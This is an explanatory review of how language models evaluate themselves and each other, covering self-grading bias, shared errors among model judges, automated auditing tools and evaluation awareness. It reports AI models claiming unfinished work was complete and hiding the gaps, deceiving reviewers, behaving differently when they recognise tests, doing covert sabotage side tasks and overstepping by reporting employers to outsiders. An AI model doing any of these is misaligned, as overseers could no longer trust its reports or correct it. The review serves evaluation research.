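A program can mark multiple-choice answers, so the study by Yuan and colleagues doesn't test for lenient grading. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, examined grading in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using translation, where an answer can be good or bad in many ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text graded its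 translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then ranked the translations of each text by grade, with rank 1 the best.

| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | Average rank on GPT-4.1's test | Average rank on Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two tests but had the widest lead on its own. The average ranks are all below 2, presumably because tied translations share the better rank.

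Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two tests. To separate test writing from grading, they had an independent program, MetricX-QE, grade translations of the texts each model had written, and had the models grade translations of texts that people had written. The table shows how many places each model gained over its rank from the other two models.

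| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Graded the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. All three models gained more when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote, but it is less clear that writing adds to the bias from grading. Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained more when they only graded, using translations of human-written texts, than when they did both. The texts differed, so the researchers warn against comparing those figures directly.

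The measure also uses the other two models' ranking as the correct one, but two models are few judges, and they may be wrong about the third. The evidence for bias from writing the test is stronger, because MetricX-QE belongs to none of the three model families.

### Repetitive texts

A model's choice of words could explain why it translates its own texts better. Xu and colleagues told the models to vary the topic, length and style of their texts. But each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were still more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics were different. The writing broke down into repeated phrases in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

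In one example, Gemini wrote in Aymara about mobile phones and repeated a word for "activities" more than 50 times. When it translated the text, it dropped the repetition and wrote a normal English sentence about "various other activities". Gemini removed repetition from its own texts somewhat more often than the other models did, but it usually kept it. Repetition remained in 90% of its translations from Aymara, compared with 94% for both GPT-4.1 and Claude. From Bemba, the figures were 81% for Gemini, 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

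This explanation fits the bias from writing, since Claude wrote no broken texts and gained the least from writing its own test. It can't account for Claude's large gain when it both wrote and graded the test. Most of that gain must come from grading.

More varied texts also reduced the bias. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 that were most alike and the 50 that were least alike. When MetricX-QE graded, the gain from writing the test was smaller with the varied texts. It fell from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also did the grading, GPT-4.1's gain hardly changed (0.28 and 0.27), and Claude still gained 0.60 places with the varied texts.

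When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 places. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater fluency in English, which lets them rely less on a few stock phrases. Gemini also showed no self-bias in Kurdish, perhaps because there is more training text in Kurdish than in Bemba or Aymara.

The researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini gained 0.02 places with English questions and 0.39 with Bemba ones, while Claude gained zero and 0.18. The researchers conclude that poor command of a language increases self-bias here too. But GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, so writing a test in a language that the model knows well doesn't guarantee that the test is fair.

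Self-bias matters less when the models differ widely in quality. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba tests. This doesn't help a capability self-map, because the same model writes and takes the test.

### Favouritism or weak grading

A model that passes its own bad answers may be favouring itself or failing to see what is wrong with them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. For questions where a model's answer was worse than a competitor's, they measured how likely the model was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how likely the model was to vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as favouritism.

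Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained when the bad answer came from another model. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant self-preference. It persisted in some cases, especially among larger Qwen models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% chance of voting for its own wrong answer, compared with about 43% for another model's.

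The 43% is as much of a problem for a capability self-map as the other 19 points. A model tends to be unable to grade the questions it gets wrong, so it passes answers it should fail on hard tasks even when it doesn't favour itself. The GPT-4o grader in Automated Capability Discovery was also too lenient on hard tasks.

Hiding the author's name from the grader therefore solves only part of the problem, though it is easy to do. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections in a task without a correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when nothing identified who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as somebody else's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

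Xu and colleagues did not tell their graders who had translated each text, yet all three models favoured their own translations. The models may have recognised their own style. They may also have misunderstood a sentence in Bemba, translated it wrongly, and then judged the translation against the same misunderstanding. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it lacks the control that Roytburg and colleagues used.

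Replacing the grader with another model from the same family isn't a reliable fix either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models favoured answers from models in their own family, or from others that behave like them.

### Mixing tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues propose having several models write the test together. Their method has four parts:

- Each model lists topics and other features that questions should cover, and every model then works from a merged list.
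- A randomly chosen model rewords each question without changing its meaning.
- All the models answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides again what the key should be.
- The final test draws questions from all the models' tests, with more from those that seem less biased.

To estimate bias without a human-made benchmark, the researchers pool all the tests and calculate every model's score on the pool. They then weight each test by how closely its scores correlate with the pooled scores, recalculate the pooled scores with those weights, and repeat until the weights settle. A test that disagrees with the others therefore gets less weight, even if it disagrees because it exposed a weakness they missed.

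The table shows the results for mathematics and language understanding, averaged over 1,000 random choices of test writers and reference models. The correlations are between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human-made benchmarks.

| Remedy | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
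| Merged topics | 0.118 | 0.789 | 0.075 | 0.691 |
| Rewording by other models | 0.107 | 0.795 | 0.076 | 0.684 |
| Revised keys | 0.111 | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.706 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| All three, tests pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| All three, tests pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, the full method cut average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

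Pooling questions from several models produced most of the reduction in self-bias. In mathematics, the three changes to the questions and keys together removed 0.02, and equal pooling then removed almost 0.08. Dilution can explain much of the effect of pooling. When three models contribute equally, each writes a third of the questions and should keep only about a third of its advantage. A self-bias of 0.10 would then fall to about 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three writers and 0.008 with seven.

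Revising the keys corrected few of them. By o3-mini's grading, 87.7% of the original mathematics keys were right, compared with 89.2% after the full treatment. Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys got slightly worse. Revision may still have made the remaining wrong keys less likely to match the writer's mistakes, which would reduce self-bias without making the keys more accurate.

A pooled test can therefore compare models fairly and still score each of them too high. If wrong answer keys added ten points to every model's score, the correlation with a human-made benchmark would not change. That error is acceptable in a ranking, but a capability self-map records how often one model succeeds, so its scores need to be accurate. The rise in correlation to 0.833 shows that pooled tests are much better at comparing models, but a model with an entry of 80% may still succeed less often than that.

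### Mistakes that models share

Pooling reduces self-bias because models make different mistakes, but they also make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins.

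Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure, but they measured overlap differently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. They calculated that percentage from all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their questions had just three possible wrong answers. The two results are compatible, because a second model can catch many of the first one's mistakes and still often give the same wrong answer when it misses one.

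Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones, which got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

Suppose the subject model answers 76 of 100 questions correctly, and another model supplies a key that is right on 85. On five questions, the subject is right and the key is wrong, which produces five false failures. Both are wrong on ten questions, and they give the same wrong answer on six of them, which produces six false passes. The subject then scores 76 − 5 + 6 = 77%, which is almost correct, although 11 answers are marked incorrectly. The errors may not cancel out within one kind of task. Where both models are weak, false passes will probably outnumber false failures, and the map will miss a real limit.

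Adding more models to a majority vote removes the mistakes that only a few of them make. Suppose nine models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on at most 2% of questions. Now suppose half of each model's mistakes are shared, so that all nine give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. The majority is then wrong on just over 10%, and adding a hundred more models with the same shared mistakes would not bring it below 10%. The shared wrong answers also look the most reliable, because the models agree on them unanimously.

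Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent information k models provide, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Since the figure can never exceed 1/φ, no number of similar models would provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

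A majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Giving better models more weight, or combining the votes with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with the correct answers available.

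These sentences are unusually hard because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the nine models also had only about two effective votes on a test of picking the better of two chatbot answers, where the majority was right far more often.

Other recent studies find the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight graders provide as much information as 3.51 independent votes. Two versions of a Qwen grader that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors, but many remain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that averaging numerical estimates doesn't remove shared errors either. Small models tended to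 err in the same direction, so 30 estimates from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

A majority vote among models can even reject right answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the votes which answer was correct.

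## What a model's account of its own risks is worth

A model's map of its own capabilities also covers dangers. An entry such as "does not sabotage the code it works on" may mean that the model lacks the skill to hide a fault from reviewers, or that it has the skill but would not use it. The first is a claim about capability and the second is about propensity, so they need different evidence. To support the first, testers have to try hard to get the model to sabotage code successfully, and find that they can't. To support the second, they have to watch what the model does when it has the opportunity. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls testing for misbehaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing for ability.

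The two claims also depend on each other. A model that doesn't try its best on a test will look unable to do the task. And evidence that a model would not misbehave is only as good as the assurance that it could not hide misbehaviour from its testers.

### "I could not do this"

A model's statement that it lacks a dangerous skill is weak evidence, because models are poor at predicting their own successes. Unlike in ordinary work, underconfidence about a dangerous skill is more harmful than overconfidence, because a developer who trusts the model's statement may leave out a safeguard.

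A failed attempt is better evidence, but only if the evaluators made a good effort to bring the skill out. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain skill. If their methods would reveal the skill nine times in ten when the model has it, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 41%.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed how much a model's test results can depend on the method. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on part of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning problems from public competitions. When they gave the model a better *scaffold*, the share of its solutions that beat the median human rose from 13.6% to 59.1%. A scaffold is the software that organises a model's reasoning and carries out its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who cite this case, add that researchers often treat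 such results as a lower bound, since another scaffold might do better.

A lower bound on a model's abilities can't show that it could not do something. That requires an upper bound, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard upper bounds are to establish. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR also found few testable predictions about long tasks. The evidence on whether the model could conceal its actions didn't come from strong attempts to draw out that ability, such as extra training.

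One disagreement between Anthropic and METR concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models when instructed to do it. Anthropic had given the model a hidden place to reason and called its score an approximate upper bound, but METR expected that additional training could raise it. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and the model's real performance was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

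A model can also look incapable because of how it tends to behave. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems.) On tasks whose results are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, the models often seemed to barely try. A low grade on such work could therefore reflect a lack of effort or a lack of ability.

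### "I would not do this"

Many published safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. This is the easiest kind of test to run, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are unlikely to represent what the same model does as an agent.

One example is a questionnaire that tells a model its developer will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would do so. An agent in that position would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about rival products and a cheerful email about a new model, and would have to work out for itself that any of this concerned its own future.

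To predict an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire, an evaluator has to assume that the model's answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, and that they carry over to the many situations of real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mostly attack the assumption about scaffolds, because an agent's circumstances differ from a questionnaire in four ways:

- An agent receives a long stream of mixed information, while a questionnaire usually gives a short description that highlights the moral issue.
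- It builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless, while a questionnaire often offers a few ready-made options.
- It reacts to the results of its earlier actions, so it can reach situations that no single question describes.
- Its scaffold prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which changes how the model processes the same facts.

In some experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without special prompts to get around their training. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Models also often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model gives conflicting answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong.

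This shows that a model's answers and actions can differ, but not how often they do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Their argument is strongest against broad conclusions, such as treating one "trustworthiness" score as valid wherever people use the model, and weaker against narrow conclusions about a particular task. Developers accept part of the criticism. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

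### When a model's answers do predict its behaviour

Some early evidence favoured self-reports. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code. The examples never described the tendency in words, yet the trained models called themselves risk-seeking or reported that their code was insecure. However, the researchers had deliberately trained these traits into the models. When Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires, the answers formed coherent profiles but did not predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks.

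The questionnaires may have been part of the problem. Broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the Big Five, the most common personality inventory, with questions about the task itself. On a Big Five item, a model might report whether it sees itself as cautious, while on a task-specific item it reports whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

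The researchers gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of yielding to group pressure (sycophancy), a test of how honestly the model states and revises its confidence, and a sorting test of implicit bias. For each task, they varied the settings and instructions to get about 54 pairs of answers and behaviour from each model, then calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour. In one version, the model did the task in the same conversation where it had answered the questions, and in the other, it did so in a new conversation with no record of its answers.

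The table shows the average correlations for task-specific questions. The last column compares a model's behaviour in the two versions, where 1 means the behaviour varied in exactly the same way in both.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
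| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behavior on honesty, sycophancy and the card game, about as high as for people's stated intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks, which could be chance. Specific questions predict behavior much better, but they leave 84% of the variation unexplained.

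The average falls to 0.25 when it includes implicit bias. On that test, a model gave more stereotyped responses when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But anyone who took the model's answer at face value would wrongly expect fewer stereotyped responses under those conditions.

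Separate conversations are closer to real use, where a model rarely sees its earlier answers. In that version, answers about honesty kept most of their predictive value, but answers about sycophancy lost all of it. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed, probably because answering the questions had influenced what they did next. If asking about a behaviour changes it, the answers are a poor guide to how the model will act when it hasn't been asked.

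Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation in any of the nine other models.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a model's answers and behaviour stay linked across conversations when training has shaped both. The results of Betley and colleagues fit this idea, since their training produced both a tendency and the model's description of it.

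The correlations don't show whether the models predict the right rates, since a model could rank the settings correctly and still put every rate far too low. The four tasks are also short text exercises, with no files to change or tools to use. They show that a model's answers to specific questions can predict its behaviour in a conversation, but not whether those answers would predict what it does as an agent.

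### Models that test for risky behaviour

Instead of asking a model about its risks, researchers can observe it in many situations, but this takes people a long time. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses two other models, an auditor and a judge, to do much of this work. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a scenario and what to look for. In one scenario, a hospital administrator asks for help with a patient's case, and the files reveal that managers will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The auditor plays the administrator and makes up the contents of the files, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The judge scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

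Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models served as auditor and judge in every combination, so each tested model had 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Some models judged themselves or closely related models, and there were slight signs of bias. GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between the two scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, which measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. Anthropic gives no figure for how well the judges agree with people and recommends that users check a sample of transcripts by hand.

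Petri's scenarios can also produce behaviour that depends more on the story than on the model's usual tendencies. In some of them, models tried to report their employer to outsiders for acts that the documents described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing a role. It also says that Petri's scores can help compare models but are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers include.

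*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that estimates how often one particular behaviour occurs. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and models write scenarios that might bring it out, play the user and score the results from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The sample covered 12 behaviours, with about three transcripts each, which is too few to show whether the judge is good at recognising any one of them.

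A rank correlation also wouldn't show whether the judge scored every conversation too high, which would push more of them past the cut-off of 7. To look for such problems, the researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human scorers agreed most often on low and high scores, which supports the counts of clear cases more than those of borderline ones.

Another check tested whether Bloom could tell ordinary models from ones instructed to display odd traits, without seeing the instructions. It succeeded for nine of the ten traits and failed for self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the instructed one. A trait that comes from an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one that emerges by accident in training, so this result doesn't show how many accidental traits Bloom would miss.

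The results also depend on which model plays the user. For one trait, an increasingly energetic tone, the scores of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. A low score for a risky behaviour can therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring it out, just as a low score on a capability test can result from a poor scaffold.

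Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Alignment is not solved*, an account of how Claude contributes to alignment research, reports that Claude now also does most of the transcript reading. This means that Claude models are judging each other. For example, Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in some tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself. This avoids direct self-grading but doesn't guard against mistakes that both models make.

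### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises a share s of the scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at rate p in the rest. The measured rate is then

(1 − s) × p.

Suppose evaluators measure an overall rate of 3%, and the rate is zero in scenarios the model recognises as tests. The rate in unrecognised scenarios is then 5% if the model recognises 40% of all scenarios, and 30% if it recognises 90%. The correction is large, and it is uncertain because evaluators can directly count only the cases in which the model mentions the test.

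Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make the scenarios more realistic. Researchers added ordinary background detail to the seed instructions, and another model sent back any message from the auditor that looked implausible. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being in a test less often, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. The drop was 21.7% with the new instructions alone and 37.2% with the check on the auditor alone.

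Because the drop is relative, a model that had recognised 40% of scenarios before would still recognise about 21%. Under the formula above, its measured rate of misbehaviour should rise by about a third. But most of the models misbehaved about as often as before. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests recognition had not been hiding much misbehaviour. The evidence is limited, though, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new scenarios, apparently because they missed the less obvious opportunities. That could have offset a rise in misbehaviour from reduced recognition.

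A model that recognises a test can look less safe in it than in real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in use, so the test could help a developer choose between models. But it gave the wrong figure for how often a model ignores warnings, which is what a risk entry would record.

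### The dispute over alignment assessments

In 2026, researchers argued over how well developers' assessments describe the models people use. A researcher at Redwood found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned than Anthropic's published descriptions suggested. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left difficult parts undone, claimed to have finished, and listed its achievements in a way that hid the gaps. Opus 4.6 did the same to a lesser degree. Yet when the researcher asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not, which was more accurate than the summary it had volunteered.

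Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when their instructions didn't tell them to look for it. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers even when the instructions named the exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could also look better than runs that had achieved more, so a self-map that relied on such reviews might record the cheating runs as more successful.

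These observations come mainly from one person's use of the models on unusually hard and long tasks, without measured rates. The researcher accepts that this explains part of the contrast with Anthropic's descriptions, but also suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own metrics and that commercial incentives may play a part. The account's advantage over a simulated test is that it concerns real work. The researcher sees a 70% chance that this behaviour will become much less of a problem within a year, but expects similar faults to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

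Developers don't claim that any one test is enough. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and agents that search for misbehaviour, because each has different weaknesses. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Alex Mallen, another researcher at Redwood, is more doubtful about the measurements, and says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings evaluators tested. Leike's approach works only if tests and observations reveal problems in time.

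Redwood's criticism is compatible with Anthropic's central claim about Opus 4.6, that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The Redwood researcher doesn't attribute the behaviour to such goals or to deliberate sabotage. But Anthropic supports its claim about the model's goals with a claim about its capabilities, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR rated its agreement with this second claim as "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and it knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

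METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

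## Checking the map against outside answers and new tasks

The weeks of public use that reassured METR were evidence from outside both the model and Anthropic's tests. Ordinary entries in a capability self-map also need independent evidence. An evaluator can check the recorded success rates against *outside answers*, which are correct answers or grades that don't rely on the subject model. The evaluator can then test whether those rates predict results on tasks the model didn't write.

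### Grading a random sample

The evaluator starts by drawing tasks at random from each area of the map and giving the model's answers to someone who can judge them, such as an accountant for spreadsheet formulas. The sample should include answers that the original grader failed, because graders sometimes fail correct answers as well as pass wrong ones. The examples in a map's written summary aren't a suitable sample. In Automated Capability Discovery, for instance, the test writer chose them because they were surprising. The person judging the answers shouldn't see the original grades, which could influence the new ones.

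Comparing the two sets of grades gives the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it fails. The pass rate it reports is then

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

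Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 and passes 80% of answers. The true rate of correct answers is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 100 answers, the grader passes about 69 of the 73 correct ones and 11 of the 27 wrong ones, for a total of 80.

The same grader is much further out in areas where the model is weak.

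| True success rate | Pass rate the grader reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | +31 points |
| 50% | 68% | +18 points |
| 73% | 80% | +7 points |
| 89% | 89% | none |
| 95% | 92% | −3 points |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain why the error changes direction. The grader has more chances to pass wrong answers when most answers are wrong, and more chances to reject correct ones when most are correct. An uncorrected map therefore makes a model's strengths and weaknesses look more alike than they are. With this grader, a real gap of 53 points between two areas appears as 29.

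The correction needs both error rates, so the F1 of 0.86 that Lu and colleagues measured is no substitute.

Both error rates are also estimates, which widens the uncertainty. Suppose a person has labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the grader passed 95 of the correct ones and rejected 60 of the wrong ones. If the grader then passes 400 of 500 new answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 83%. The uncorrected interval is 76% to 83%, which is much narrower but excludes the corrected estimate of 73%.

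Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the raw grades almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals for six models contained the right value at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

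A poor grader can make the correction almost useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.4, the denominator is 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

Labelling answers in every area is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the grader's error rates once and apply them to the whole map. The formula allows this only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across areas, though the success rate can differ. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of differing success rates by keeping the true rate at 50% and varying the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed accurate, while three other methods that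 use human labels became inaccurate.

That is a risky assumption for a self-map, because the judge in Automated Capability Discovery was more lenient on hard tasks. Suppose the specificity is 0.60 in general but 0.40 in a hard area where the model succeeds 20% of the time. The grader reports a 67% success rate, and a correction based on 0.60 lowers this only to 49%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates graders' error rates separately for different kinds of output. Doing this for a self-map would mean labelling some answers in each area.

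Researchers sometimes rely on a single set of error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a test on 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its verdicts on up to 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge that this assumes the rates are constant. That assumption is easier to accept for one narrow judgement than for a map that covers tasks from recipes to advanced mathematics.

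### How little a small sample can show

If an accountant grades 20 of a model's answers and passes 16, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. For a success rate near 80%, narrowing that interval to ten points either way takes about 62 graded answers, and narrowing it to five points takes about 246. A map with 25 areas, like the one GPT-4o made of itself, would need about 1,550 graded answers for the ten-point margin in every area and 6,150 for the five-point margin.

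Small samples can also make a model look weak in areas where it isn't. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in all 25 areas, and an evaluator grades 20 answers in each. There is a 56% chance that at least one area will score 60% or lower. Because the lowest score may be due to chance, the evaluator should retest that area on fresh tasks before calling it a limit.

Repeated attempts add less information than new tasks, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. The formula that Kohli used for votes also applies here. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks make 100 attempts, but if the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, they provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent attempts. The study of AI reviewers allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs when it calculated its intervals.

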